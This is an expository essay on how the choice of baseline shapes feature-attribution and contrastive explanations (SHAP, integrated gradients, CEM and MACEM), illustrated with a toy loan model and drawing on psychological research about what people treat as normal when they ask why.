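The same rule is more worrying when the matching feature is group membership. Merrick and Taly use a toy model for a moving company, adapted from earlier work, whose two yes-or-no features are whether the applicant is male and whether they are a good lifter. In their invented data, 90% of applicants are men.

One version of the model hires every man and no woman. The mode is "male", so a man who gets the job sees an attribution of zero for his sex, which is the only thing the model considered. A rejected woman sees −1. The discrimination is fully visible in her explanation and absent from his. An auditor who looked only at the explanations of successful applicants would find nothing, because they are all men. (People have a similar habit of explaining the group that seems atypical.)

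It might seem that comparing with the whole table instead of one row would fix this. Merrick and Taly show that it doesn't, using a second version of the model, which hires only men who are good lifters. This version treats the two features alike, since an applicant needs both. Yet for a man who is a good lifter, Kernel SHAP gives 0.050 to being male and 0.450 to lifting. The figures follow from averaging one comparison for each kind of applicant in the data:

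| Comparison applicant | Share of the data | Prediction | Attribution to "male" | Attribution to "good lifter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not a good lifter | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Man, not a good lifter | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Man, good lifter | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Being male gets credit only in comparisons with women, and the data contain few women. In the version that hires all men, Kernel SHAP gives a hired man 0.10 for his sex, which is the share of women. If 99% of applicants were men, he would get 0.01. Merrick and Taly conclude that methods tied to the data "under-attribute" common values. A reference distribution reduces the credit for a common value in proportion to how common it is, whereas the average example removes it.

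The symmetry axiom doesn't prevent the unequal credit. It applies only if the two features also have equal values in the baseline, and a man who isn't a good lifter has a 1 for sex and a 0 for lifting. Giving every combination of features equal weight does give both features the same credit, 0.375, but the same approach put −0.79 on capital gain.

### The same gap in images

The missing credit is easy to see in images. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) applies integrated gradients to a network that classifies photographs. With a black image as the baseline, the method can't highlight black pixels, even when they are part of the object, such as the black parts of a killer whale. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee describe the method as blind to the baseline colour. Any other single-colour baseline causes the same problem for pixels of that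 colour. Random noise doesn't fully remove the problem either, because some random pixels will resemble the ones they replace by chance.

Schut and colleagues give a more recent example with a toucan, which has both black and nearly white areas. They tried five baselines, and the network gave each a probability below 0.5% of being a toucan, but the resulting maps of important pixels all looked different. One baseline was all zeros after the software had shifted the inputs to have a mean of zero, so it was the average colour rather than black. Similarly, if a lender subtracts each column's mean from a table, a baseline of zeros is an average example made from means, whether or not anyone intended it.

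Sturmfels and colleagues also describe a medical case that supports using a typical value as the baseline. Suppose a patient has a blood sugar level of 0, which is fatal. If the baseline is all zeros, integrated gradients gives blood sugar no importance in the patient's high predicted risk. With the median level as the baseline, the reading of 0 could receive a large attribution, while a normal reading would receive none. The average example still leaves one value without attribution, but for blood sugar, a doctor would probably want that value to be the normal one.

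### Testing the reply that zero is correct

Sturmfels and colleagues defend the zeros by arguing that a baseline represents missing features and that nobody would want a method to highlight missing features as important. This works for a black image if black means that nothing is there. But applicant 2's housing isn't missing, because she rents, and renting lowers her score by 6 points.

A better defence treats the baseline as a foil rather than as absence. Merrick and Taly take this view and read every attribution as relative to the chosen reference, without claiming that the reference is neutral. The explanation then shows how a case differs from the typical one. Applicant 2 earns less and owes less than the typical applicant, and they both rent. Zero for housing is therefore correct, since any other number would imply a difference that doesn't exist. The hired man's zero is also correct,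 since being male doesn't set him apart from the typical applicant.

So the defence succeeds on its own terms, but readers are likely to take "Housing: 0" to mean that housing has no influence on the comparison, when it means only that housing doesn't differ between the two rows. If applicant 2 and the average example both owned their homes, they would score 24 and 30, and the gap would be −6 instead of −2. Her income would still get −10, but her lower debt would get +4 instead of +8, because the formula counts an owner's debt only once. Renting is therefore part of the reason that the gap is −2, and its effect is included in the +8 for debt.

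The lender would reject the average example too, so the comparison also leaves out whatever keeps both rows below 35, including the double counting of their debts.

A zero attribution is sometimes useful to the user. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected applicant may be best served by a baseline that matches her on the features she can't change, such as age. Those features then get zero, and the explanation focuses on what she could change. The average example instead gives zero to the features on which she is typical. If she is older than the median applicant but has the most common type of housing, her age stays in the explanation and her housing, which she might be able to change, drops out.

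Even with well-chosen zeros, attributions don't serve as advice. Schut and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method satisfying both linearity and the sum rule can beat random guessing at certain tasks, including recourse, which means finding changes that would improve an outcome. Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both satisfy these axioms. The lender has to change the housing value in applicant 2's row and run the model again to find out what owning a home would do for her. A lender that reports only attributions could at least print the baseline's value beside hers, so that she can see that her attribution for housing is zero because the two values match.

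## Searching for contrasts around the average values

The contrastive explanations method (CEM) also changes applicant 2's row and runs the model again, but an algorithm looks for the changes. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues developed it for neural networks in *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018). CEM works with the predicted class instead of the score, so the lender's threshold matters again and the explanation comes closer to answering applicant 2's question about approval.

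CEM returns two altered versions of each input. The pertinent positive keeps as little of the input as possible while the model still predicts the same class. The pertinent negative adds as little as possible to make the model predict a different class. The terms come from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but if she has no sputum or chills, it is probably flu. Her cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives, and the missing sputum and chills are pertinent negatives.

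### When zero means that nothing is there

Keeping and adding features only make sense if some value means "nothing there", and CEM uses zero. This suits handwritten digits on a black background, where a zero pixel is empty. CEM explained one image of a 3 partly by the absence of a horizontal stroke at the top that would have turned it into a 5.

Dhurandhar and colleagues described a set of company invoices by events that either happened or didn't, such as the vendor appearing on a list of risky vendors, so zero suits these data too. Experts reviewed explanations for 45 invoices and accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of invoices, so these may be averages over several experts. The experts also reviewed explanations from LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input, and accepted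 86.6% of those used in place of pertinent positives.

The invoices had three risk levels, so the search also determined which level served as the foil. One medium-risk invoice could have moved to low or high risk, and CEM contrasted it with high risk because that took a smaller change. Someone who wanted to know why the invoice wasn't low risk would instead have learned why it wasn't high risk.

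Zero is less suitable as a "no signal" value for incomes and ages. For colour images, the 2018 paper suggests using the median or mode of all pixel values instead. In 2019, Dhurandhar and colleagues applied the same idea to tables in their model agnostic contrastive explanations method (MACEM), using the median or mode of each column.

### Two objectives and two constraints

MACEM needs only the class probabilities that a model returns, so it also works for decision trees. As before, *x* is the input and *b* the baseline, here the row of base values. Write *z* for the altered row. Let *f*_own be the model's confidence in the class it gave *x*, and *f*_other its highest confidence in any other class. For a pertinent positive, MACEM minimises

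*c* × max{*f*_other(*z*) − *f*_own(*z*), −κ} + β Σ |*z*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ| + Σ (*z*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)² − γ *p*(*z*)

and for a pertinent negative it minimises

*c* × max{*f*_own(*z*) − *f*_other(*z*), −κ} + β Σ |*z*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| + Σ (*z*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)² − γ *p*(*z*)

The term weighted by *c* penalizes rows with the wrong class. Once the right class leads by the margin κ, a bigger lead does not reduce the penalty further.

The two sums together form a penalty called the elastic net. The absolute values shrink small differences to exactly zero, so few features differ, and the squares discourage large differences. The penalty applies to a pertinent positive's distance from the base values and to a pertinent negative's distance from the input.

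The last term rewards realistic rows, because *p*(*z*) is an estimate of how probable *z* is in the data. CEM instead uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its inputs, and penalises rows that the network reproduces badly. In December 2018, *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Models* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) described the first version of MACEM, which had the same penalty. The term is optional in all versions.

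Each search also has a constraint, which applies to every feature separately:

- For a pertinent positive, |*z*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ| ≤ |*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|. No feature may end up further from its base value than it started.
- For a pertinent negative, |*z*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ| ≥ |*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|. No feature may end up closer. (The formula in the paper has a strict inequality, which would force every feature to change, but the definition in words says "at least as far away".)

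If no feature can be negative and every base value is zero, these rules are the same as CEM's original ones, which allow only deletions for a pertinent positive and only additions for a pertinent negative. Base values in the middle of a feature's range have a side effect that zero doesn't, as the loan example shows.

### What the rejected applicants learn

Suppose MACEM finds the exact minimum, with a margin of zero and no realism term. The base values are those of the average example, (40, 10, rent), and applicant 2's row is (30, 6, rent).

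Her pertinent positive may have any income from 30 to 50 and any debt from 6 to 14, but its housing status must be renting. The average example meets these conditions, and the lender rejects it too, with a score of 20. Because the average example consists of the base values, no other row can be closer to them, so it is her pertinent positive. It keeps none of her own characteristics, so the explanation is empty.

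The same happens to applicants 1 and 3, and to anyone else the lender rejects. The result does show that the lender also rejects the typical applicant, but it doesn't single out anything about applicant 2. Dhurandhar and colleagues notice that many inputs in a class can share a pertinent positive, which they think gives the explanation "a global feel".

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, are less favourable. When the base row has the same class as the input, the pertinent positive is the base row itself, which they consider uninformative. They suggest then showing only the pertinent negative, or fixing some features at their original values. In their experiments, they standardised the data, which made the mean the base value of every feature. They then left out all inputs with the same class as that average row, which a lender could not do with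 its rejected applicants.

Applicant 4, whom the lender approved, gets a better answer. She earns 60 and matches the average example on debt and housing. A renter with a debt of 10 needs an income of 55 for approval, so her pertinent positive is (55, 10, rent). This shows that she got the loan because of her income.

Pertinent negatives should be more useful to the rejected applicants. Applicant 2 would reach the 35 she needs with an income of 47 if nothing else changed. But her income is 10 below the base value and the constraint doesn't allow it to get any closer, so it must either stay at 30 or below or rise to 50 or above. She can't be approved at 30 or below, because even an owner with no debt would score only 30. Her pertinent negative therefore has an income of 50, with her debt and housing unchanged, and scores 38, which is more than she needs.

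In general, if a value *x* lies below its base value *b*, the constraint rules out everything between *x* and 2*b* − *x*. The gap is widest for the least typical people:

| Applicant | Income | Income that would be enough | Incomes ruled out | Income in the pertinent negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 43 | between 20 and 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 47 | between 30 and 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 55 | none | 55 |

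Applicant 1 has the lowest income of the three and, because she has little debt, also needs the least income for approval. Yet her pertinent negative has the highest income. Anyone who reads these rows as targets would tell her to earn 17 more than necessary.

For applicant 3, the search finds the right income but misses another option. She owns her home and owes 20, so cutting her debt to 5 would also get her approved. The constraint rules this out because a pertinent negative cannot move a feature towards its typical value, and 5 is closer than 20 to the base value of 10.

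With a base value of zero, the incomes would have no gap, because any increase moves away from zero. An income of 47 would then have been allowed for applicant 2.

A figure caption in the first version of MACEM suggests that Dhurandhar and colleagues pictured the search staying on the same side of the base value as the input. Their formula doesn't require this. If it did, applicant 2's income could only fall, and she would have no pertinent negative.

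This search has the most room to change features that match the average example, whereas Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients always give those features zero attribution. For example, a renter with an income of 40 and a debt of 4 scores 32. MACEM could change her housing from renting to owning, which would raise her score to 36 and get her approved. Owning has a value of 0.5 on the frequency scale, so with incomes in thousands this is also a smaller change than raising her income by 3.

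### How the search runs

Both methods improve the altered row step by step, using an algorithm called FISTA. Each step moves the row in the direction that lowers the objective fastest, sets very small changes to zero, and then replaces the result with the nearest row that the constraint allows. Part of each move carries over into the next as momentum. At the end, the method returns the row with the smallest penalty among those with the required class.

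CEM repeats this for nine values of *c*, with 1,000 steps each. If the search never finds the required class, the next value of *c* is ten times larger.

A neural network can supply the slopes that FISTA needs, but MACEM has to estimate them from the model's outputs. It nudges the row a small distance μ in a random direction *u*, records how much the output changes, and averages over *q* directions. For a function *g* of *d* features, the estimate is

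∇*g*(*z*) ≈ (*d*/*q*) Σ [*g*(*z* + μ*u*ⱼ) − *g*(*z*)] / μ × *u*ⱼ

Both versions of the MACEM paper divide by μ a second time, which appears to be a slip. Dhurandhar and colleagues used 50 directions and 100 steps in their experiments. With one extra query per step for the unchanged row, a single search takes about 5,100 queries.

They also bound the error of this estimate, but the bound gives little assurance in their tests. It assumes a smooth function, and trees and forests aren't smooth. It also grows with (*q* + *d*)/*q*, which is about 98 for their smell dataset because that dataset has so many features.

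The gap around the base value can also stall the search for a pertinent negative. For applicant 2, the search starts at an income of 30. If a step takes the income to 39, the nearest allowed value is 30 again. The search reaches 50 only if a single step goes beyond 40. Pertinent positives don't have this problem, because their allowed values form an unbroken range. Dhurandhar and colleagues report that their searches produce fewer candidate negatives than positives. They suggest this is because most early steps don't change the class. The gap may also contribute.

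### The tests against LIME

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested MACEM on two credit datasets and on data about astronomy, spinal conditions and smells. They trained decision trees of depth five or less and forests of 100 trees on 75% of each dataset, explained the predictions for the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They turned off the realism term throughout.

LIME doesn't produce pertinent positives or negatives, so the researchers built substitutes. For a positive, they took the features with negative LIME weights for the predicted class and set them to their base values. For a negative, they did the same to the features with positive weights.

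They used three measures. The first is how often the altered row has the right class, meaning the original class for a positive and any other class for a negative. The second is how well each method's ranking of the features agrees with a ranking made by resetting features and checking the class probability. The third is how many of the features in an "ideal" positive or negative each method identifies. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the five datasets.

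| Measure | MACEM, trees | LIME, trees | MACEM, forests | LIME, forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right class, positives | 100% | 33–96% | 100% | 46–91% |
| Right class, negatives | 100% | 10–49% | 100% | 9–41% |
| Ranking correlation, positives | 0.55–0.71 | 0.48–0.64 | 0.20–0.73 | −0.02 to 0.62 |
| Ranking correlation, negatives | 0.70–0.81 | 0.53–0.70 | 0.33–0.82 | 0.23–0.65 |
| Ideal features found, positives | 79–98% | 68–84% | 71–94% | 31–86% |
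| Ideal features found, negatives | 62–94% | 48–69% | 30–100% | 14–89% |

MACEM did better than LIME in 19 of the 20 comparisons on ranking and 19 of the 20 on ideal features, but each measure favours MACEM in some way.

MACEM discards every row with the wrong class before it returns an answer, so the 100% scores follow from the design, as Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge. An empty explanation like applicant 2's would also count as a success, and they don't report how many of their pertinent positives were empty.

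LIME's low scores for pertinent negatives reflect the substitutes more than LIME. A pertinent negative has to move features away from the base values, but substitution moves them towards those values. For applicant 2, every mixture of her row and the average example scores between 10 and 28, so no choice of features to replace could have produced an approval.

For positives, the ranking test resets features to MACEM's own base values. MACEM also measures a feature's importance by its distance from those values, whereas LIME ranks features by the coefficients of its simple model, which are unrelated to the base values.

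The test of ideal features is the most doubtful. Nobody knows the ideal answer, so Dhurandhar and colleagues used the training row closest to the base values that met the definition. If MACEM's own answer was even closer, they used that as the ideal, which meant comparing MACEM with itself.

The expert reviews are more independent. One expert in finance and one in neuroscience each judged whether explanations were reasonable, without knowing which method had produced them. These are the numbers they accepted out of 50:

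| Expert and model | MACEM positives | LIME positives | MACEM negatives | LIME negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, tree | 41 | 34 | 39 | 15 |
| Finance, forest | 44 | 27 | 38 | 19 |
| Neuroscience, tree | 43 | 34 | 40 | 18 |
| Neuroscience, forest | 41 | 32 | 39 | 20 |

The results for positives are the best evidence in MACEM's favour, although they depend on one expert in each field. The larger difference for negatives is harder to interpret, because most of LIME's substitutes didn't change the class and an expert would have been right to reject them whatever she thought of LIME.

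### Reruns and successors

The journal version of MACEM, *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Classification Models* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2024), appeared five years later. Independent researchers seem to have rerun CEM more often than MACEM, perhaps because its code is easier to get. The CEM paper links to a public repository, while the first version of the MACEM paper links to IBM's own GitHub server. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) introduced a Python library for comparing methods that suggest changes to an input, and others have used the library to run CEM.

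One such rerun gave much lower success rates than the original paper. Dhurandhar and colleagues reported that CEM's pertinent negatives changed the class in 100% of cases on all three of their datasets. *FCx* (2026), which ran CEM through CARLA on four datasets of personal records, lists validity scores of 85.00 and 54.59 on two of them. Validity usually means the percentage of altered rows that get the intended class. The settings could explain the difference, or the original figures may leave out searches that found nothing. CEM had the best sparsity results on all four datasets, which fits its penalty on every changed feature.

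*MCCE* (2021) gives an example of such a sparse answer for a 39-year-old man in the Adult Income data. CEM raised his capital gain from 2,174 to 5,945 and changed nothing else, which makes the explanation short but gives him little to act on. MACEM's constraint would allow the same change, since the median capital gain is zero.

Other users have run into nearly empty positives. *Explainable AI meets Healthcare* (2020) applied CEM to heart disease data and got pertinent positives with values close to 0, which it explains as the minimum needed for the prediction. Seldon's *Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) applied to Iris dataset* explains why a model classified a flower as versicolor. The pertinent negative moves towards virginica and the pertinent positive moves away from it. Versicolor's petal size is between those of the other two species, so the median flower is probably a versicolor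 too. An exact search from the medians would then return the median flower itself.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Contrastive Explanation Method* warns that results can be very sensitive to the method's settings and that the altered examples can be impossible. Seldon recommends checking whether explanations change with the weights in the objective. Packt's textbook section *Comparing with CEM* adds that CEM suits continuous and ordered features best, because it expects to subtract from a feature until it gets the result it needs. MACEM does order categories, but by frequency rather than by their effect on the model.

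Artelt and Hammer removed most of these settings by treating the class as a strict requirement instead of a weighted penalty. For several common types of model, this allows an efficient search with guarantees about the solution. They find a pertinent positive in two phases. The first moves as many features as possible to their base values, and the second returns the remaining ones as close as possible to their original values. Applicant 4's income would fall to 55 in the first phase and return to 60 in the second, so the explanation would show her real income.

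Their results also raise doubts about whether the two halves of the explanation complement each other. Dhurandhar and colleagues had found that, for over 80% of inputs in two datasets, the pertinent positives involved features near the top of the decision tree and the pertinent negatives involved features further down. Artelt and Hammer likewise describe the overlap between the two in their tests as relatively small. But with logistic regression, on all four datasets, each pertinent positive had only one feature that differed from its base value, and the reported overlap was also exactly one, so the pertinent negative always changed that same feature. Artelt and Hammer's pertinent negatives have no base-value constraint, so MACEM's might overlap less.

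Artelt and Hammer dropped that constraint because they treat a pertinent negative as an ordinary counterfactual, the smallest change that leads to a different class. If only income can change, the pertinent negative for applicant 2 would be an income of 47. Recent work often takes a similar approach. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) includes CEM among the 14 methods in its library of counterfactual explanations. *ReasonX* (2026) uses the conditions along the paths of a decision tree to find the nearest row with a different prediction. This requires a measure of distance from the applicant but no typical applicant as a baseline.

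## Whether people mean the typical case when they ask why

Many counterfactual methods have dropped the typical applicant and compare applicant 2 with the nearest row that the lender would approve. A lender that keeps the average example as its default needs a reason to think that it belongs in her explanation. The usual reason is psychological, and it has three premises:

1. When people ask why something happened and name no foil, they contrast it with the normal case.
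2. The normal case is the statistically typical one.
3. The medians and modes of the training data capture the typical case.

If all three premises are true, the average example is the foil that applicant 2 had in mind but didn't mention. Some evidence supports each one, but premise 1 seems weakest for people like her, who want to know why they didn't get what they asked for.

### Faulty seals and oxygen

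The idea that people explain events by what was abnormal about them goes back to the legal theorists Hart and Honoré. Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, turned it into a psychological theory, the abnormal conditions focus model, in which people pick out a condition that was necessary for the event and abnormal given what the speaker and listener both know. Miller repeats their example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. The explosion required both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere. People name the seals because most shuttles don't have faulty ones, whereas oxygen is present at every launch.

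Attribution against a typical baseline gives the same answer. Oxygen has the same value in the typical launch, so it gets zero and the seals get all the credit. This agreement is probably the best psychological support for giving zero to features that match the average example.

Hilton and Slugoski argued against models in which people find causes by covariation, that is, by checking what is present when the effect occurs and absent when it doesn't. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) describes the standard experiment. Participants read that John laughed at a comedian, and they learn whether other people laugh at this comedian, whether John laughs at other comedians, and whether he has laughed at this one before. Then they say what caused the laughter. Hilton and Slugoski pointed to systematic differences between people's answers and the models' predictions, and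 ran two experiments to test the abnormal-conditions account.

Later experiments in *Attribution in conversational context* also supported the account. Speakers explained an event differently depending on what they believed the person asking knew about it. But this makes a fixed baseline harder to justify, because what counts as abnormal depends partly on who is asking.

Other evidence comes from studies of how people imagine events turning out differently. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky that Miller describes, participants read about Mr Jones, who died when a truck hit his car. In one version he had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had left work early. Participants completed an "if only" sentence as a member of his family might, and each group tended to undo whatever was unusual in its version. When participants took the side of the truck driver's family, they more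 often undid something the driver had done, so they weren't simply undoing the least probable event.

People also regret a bad outcome more when it follows from unusual behaviour than when it follows from routine. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) replicated this finding in two preregistered studies with 684 participants.

However, regretting an accident or imagining undoing it differs from asking why it happened. These studies show that abnormal conditions stand out as causes, which is a weaker claim than premise 1. Miller partly fills the gap by noting that people mostly ask why about events they themselves find abnormal or unexpected. The foil is then the event they expected, which may not be the typical one.

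### When the typical applicant fails too

Comparing Challenger with a typical shuttle helps explain the explosion because most shuttles don't explode. But the lender's typical applicant is also rejected, so comparing applicant 2 with that applicant can't explain her rejection.

Miller reports the philosopher Germund Hesslow's definition of explanation, in which an explanation contrasts an object that has a certain property with a reference class of objects that lack it. If the property is rejection, an average example that was also rejected can't be in the reference class, so the definition excludes comparing the two.

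A rejected loan applicant who asks why usually means "why was I rejected rather than approved?" She can leave out "rather than approved" because people apply for loans to get them. When Hilton asks why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan, he considers two foils, neither of them a normal case: defeating Japan by conventional means and dropping the bomb on North Korea in 1951.

A defender of premise 1 could reply that rejection was abnormal for applicant 2, because she expected approval. In *Norm Theory* (1986), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller (not the Miller who wrote the survey) argue that people compare events with alternatives they imagine as well as with cases they remember. They give the example of Marty, an emotional man who was fond of his aunt. An observer may be surprised if he doesn't cry at her funeral, even if he rarely cries and nobody else there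 is crying. Similarly, applicant 2 may be surprised by her rejection even though the lender rejects three applicants in five. But then her foil is an imagined approval, so a defender who keeps premise 1 this way can no longer use the typical applicant as the foil.

Context may also explain why people ignore oxygen. Cheng and Novick (1991) compare three ways to distinguish causes from conditions that merely enable an event. One relies on abnormality and another on what would be informative to the person asking. The third, which is the basis of their own model, relies on covariation within a focal set, the set of events that the context leads people to consider. Renting can't be a cause of applicant 2's low score if the context suggests comparing her with other renters, but it can if the context suggests comparing her with all applicants.

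### An expected value that nobody expects

The same doubt applies to Shapley values in general. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the usual version has the model's mean prediction as an implicit foil, so it explains why the model made this prediction rather than the mean one. But there may be no case with the mean prediction, so the expected value may not be "expected" by anyone who understands the situation. The five applicants have a mean score of 30, which none of them received, and the mean of their yes-or-no decisions is 0.4, where 1 is an approval and 0 is a denial.

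The average example avoids part of this problem because it is an actual input whose values the lender can show to the applicant, and the model gives it a score of 20. But applicant 2 had no more reason to expect a score of 20 than a score of 30.

Kumar and colleagues also question the averaging. Each time a feature switches from its baseline value to its actual value, the change in the prediction is the answer to a different contrastive question. A Shapley value averages these answers, whereas people select the contrasts that matter to them. Applicant 3's −15 for debt, for instance, is an average of changes of −20 and −10, and no single switch of her debt lowers the score by 15. Using one baseline row instead of many doesn't help, because the value is still averaged over the orders in which features are switched.

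They illustrate the point with Lipton's example of beetles whose wings grow unusually long, which takes a certain temperature and either of two mutations. Lipton thinks that people prefer to cite the temperature, even when they know which mutation the beetle has, because the temperature is necessary and neither mutation is. If the baseline is a beetle with neither mutation at another temperature, Baseline Shapley gives half the credit to the temperature and half to the mutation that the beetle has. Comparing one beetle with one baseline can't show that the other mutation would have had the same effect.

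Their last example shows that an attribution can mislead when the foil isn't an outcome the person wants. A model with one feature returns 2 − (*x* − 1)², and *x* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with *x* = 1 gets a score of 2, while the mean prediction is 0, so her attribution is +2. She might conclude that a higher *x* would raise her score, but 2 is already the maximum. With the average example as the baseline, the attribution would be +1, which is just as misleading.

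### Three hours of television

Premise 2 equates the normal with the typical. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, tested whether people do the same. They asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as the number of hours of television that a person watches in a day. One group guessed the average, another gave the ideal, and a third said what was normal. These are some of the mean answers:

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
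|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 5.37 | 7.31 | 6.77 |
| Lies told a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Books read a year | 10.07 | 26.15 | 9.90 |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 |

For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount was between the average and the ideal. By chance, this would happen for about a third of them. Doctors' lateness and books read were among the six exceptions. Across all 20, the average predicted the normal amount about twice as strongly as the ideal did, with regression weights of 0.70 and 0.33 on a logarithmic scale.

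The recipe uses medians, but taking "normal" to mean the median could explain only some of people's answers. A few prolific liars would raise the mean number of lies but not the median, so people thinking of the median would give a lower number than people thinking of the mean. That could explain the answers about lies and perhaps television. It explains the exercise answers poorly, because a few very active people would also pull the mean above the median, yet the normal amount was higher than the average.

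Bear and Knobe's last study makes the median explanation even less likely. They showed people pictures of 100 "stagnars", an invented hunting tool, each with a grade for how well it worked. They picked the best length at random for each participant. Some participants then adjusted a picture until it looked like a normal stagnar, and those given a longer best length made it longer. Others produced an average stagnar, and their answers didn't shift towards the best length.

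The ideal has much less influence on some judgements. When a different group rated amounts of television as large or small, the dividing line was at 3.83 hours, close to the average of 4. Bear and Knobe suggest this may be partly because the amounts in the question were always centred on the average.

People's sense of what is typical of a category also includes what they consider ideal. In another study, participants rated descriptions of grandmothers. The most average grandmother loved her grandchildren but was occasionally grumpy and wanted to be alone. Participants rated a sweeter grandmother, who told stories and knitted, as less average but more prototypical.

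For the lender, mixing ideals into the baseline could reverse part of an explanation. Suppose people think the ideal debt is 0 and therefore see 5, halfway between the ideal and the median of 10, as a normal debt. Changing the baseline debt from 10 to 5 changes the attribution to applicant 2's debt of 6 from +8 to −2, because her debt is below the median but slightly above what seems normal.

In *The Average Isn't Normal*, Cowles and Knobe say that scientists depart from ordinary thought when they compare things with a purely statistical average. They trace this habit to the nineteenth century. Physicians had used "normal" to mean healthy, but by 1900 the word could also mean average. Today scientists routinely subtract the mean from every value in a column. Attributions against an average baseline are similar because they depend on how far each value is from a typical one.

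So the average example is closer to a scientist's idea of normal than to an applicant's. That is an objection to premise 2, but not necessarily to the baseline. A lender using the ordinary notion of normal would have to decide how much people ought to owe, and few applicants would want their lender to build that judgement into the explanation.

### A new norm for every event

Norm theory, like the recipe for the average example, treats each attribute separately. Kahneman and Miller propose that an event brings a set of cases to mind, and that people form a norm for each attribute from those cases. A value's normality is its availability divided by that of the attribute's most available value, which therefore has a normality of 1. If someone remembered the five applicants equally well, renting would have a normality of 1 and owning would have 2/3. A row with the most normal value of each attribute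 would be an average example built from modes.

However, the set of cases differs for each event. Norm theory's central claim is that people compute norms after the event, and that each event "brings its own frame of reference into being". Kahneman and Miller describe a diner who sees a guest at the next table taste the soup and wince. If a second guest then tastes the soup and stifles a cry, the diner isn't surprised, but would have been a minute earlier. The first guest's reaction changed the diner's norm, even though the statistics of how people eat soup stayed the same.

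They also think that an event evokes only cases that share its immutable features, the ones people don't imagine being different. There may be only half a dozen such cases, or fewer. If that is right, applicant 2 compares herself with a handful of people she knows or can imagine, and the lender's table doesn't affect the comparison.

One passage in their paper is more favorable to fixed baselines. They think it likely that people eventually store summary statistics for norms they use repeatedly. A loan officer who has read thousands of applications might therefore have something like the average example in mind. The average example would then be a better default for explanations to the lender's staff than to applicants, who apply only occasionally.

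### Which people count as typical

Even an applicant who compares herself with a typical case may have her own peers in mind. Miller quotes Lipton's view that a sensible contrast needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, because otherwise "we do not know where to begin". Miller infers that people could use this similarity to work out which foil someone means, and this is a reason to compare a homeowner with other homeowners.

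For applicant 3, who owns her home, this changes the explanation completely. The medians for the two owners in the table are an income of 65 and a debt of 25, which gives a score of 40:

| Baseline for applicant 3 | Gap | Income | Debt | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average example, all applicants | 0 | 0 | −15 | +15 |
| Average example, owners only | −20 | −25 | +5 | 0 |

She has an ordinary income and too much debt compared with everyone, but a low income and slightly less debt than usual compared with other owners. Only the second comparison helps if she wants to know what sets her apart from people in her position.

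A peer baseline works less well for Applicant 2. Her own values are the medians for the three renters, as they were for the three rejected applicants, so all her attributions would again be zero. If the lender left her out when calculating the medians, the baseline would have an income of 40 and a debt of 7, and her attributions would be −10 for income and +2 for debt.

Comparing an applicant with her peers doesn't give a unique baseline either. Applicant 2 belongs to the group of renters, but also to the group of people with low incomes and, presumably, to the group of people her age in her town. Each group has its own medians. Premise 3 therefore needs a claim about which group she has in mind, and that claim can't come from the training data.

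### The group that gets explained

An unstated norm also affects how people explain differences between groups. Miller, Taylor and Buck (1991) found that people explaining differences between men and women tended to describe whichever sex they saw as atypical of the category, such as women among voters. Hegarty and Pratto (2001) found the same tendency in explanations of differences between gay and straight men, which focused on gay men. These explanations could have focused on either group, since a difference between two groups involves both equally.

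Using the mode as a baseline does something similar automatically. In the moving company's hiring model, where most applicants are men, only women's explanations mention sex, because the most common value of a feature gets no credit. Someone who reads many such explanations could easily conclude that being a man is the default and that being a woman is unusual and needs explaining.

Cowles and Knobe cite historical work on a comparable problem in medicine. Biomedical researchers used "normal controls" who were supposed to be average, but the choice came with assumptions about ideal body types and about how far findings from male bodies apply to everyone. The mode can make one group the standard without anyone holding such an assumption, because it only requires that group to be the largest in the data, which may only reflect who applied in the past.

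Keeping the norm unstated makes this worse. A reader who sees only "Sex: −1" isn't told that the comparison is with a typical applicant, who is a man, and so can't object to it.

### What a fixed norm is good for

Despite these problems, someone who can't name a foil still needs one. Miller suggests inferring it from what is abnormal, or from cues such as gestures and eye gaze, but a lender that rejects applicants by letter can't see their gestures or gaze. Users who have a foil in mind can replace the default if the software lets them choose the reference.

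A fixed baseline is also public, unlike a norm in someone's head. The lender can print "income 40, debt 10, rents" at the top of every explanation, and an applicant or regulator can dispute those values. The explanations are repeatable too, since the same row gets the same one until the lender changes the model or the baseline.

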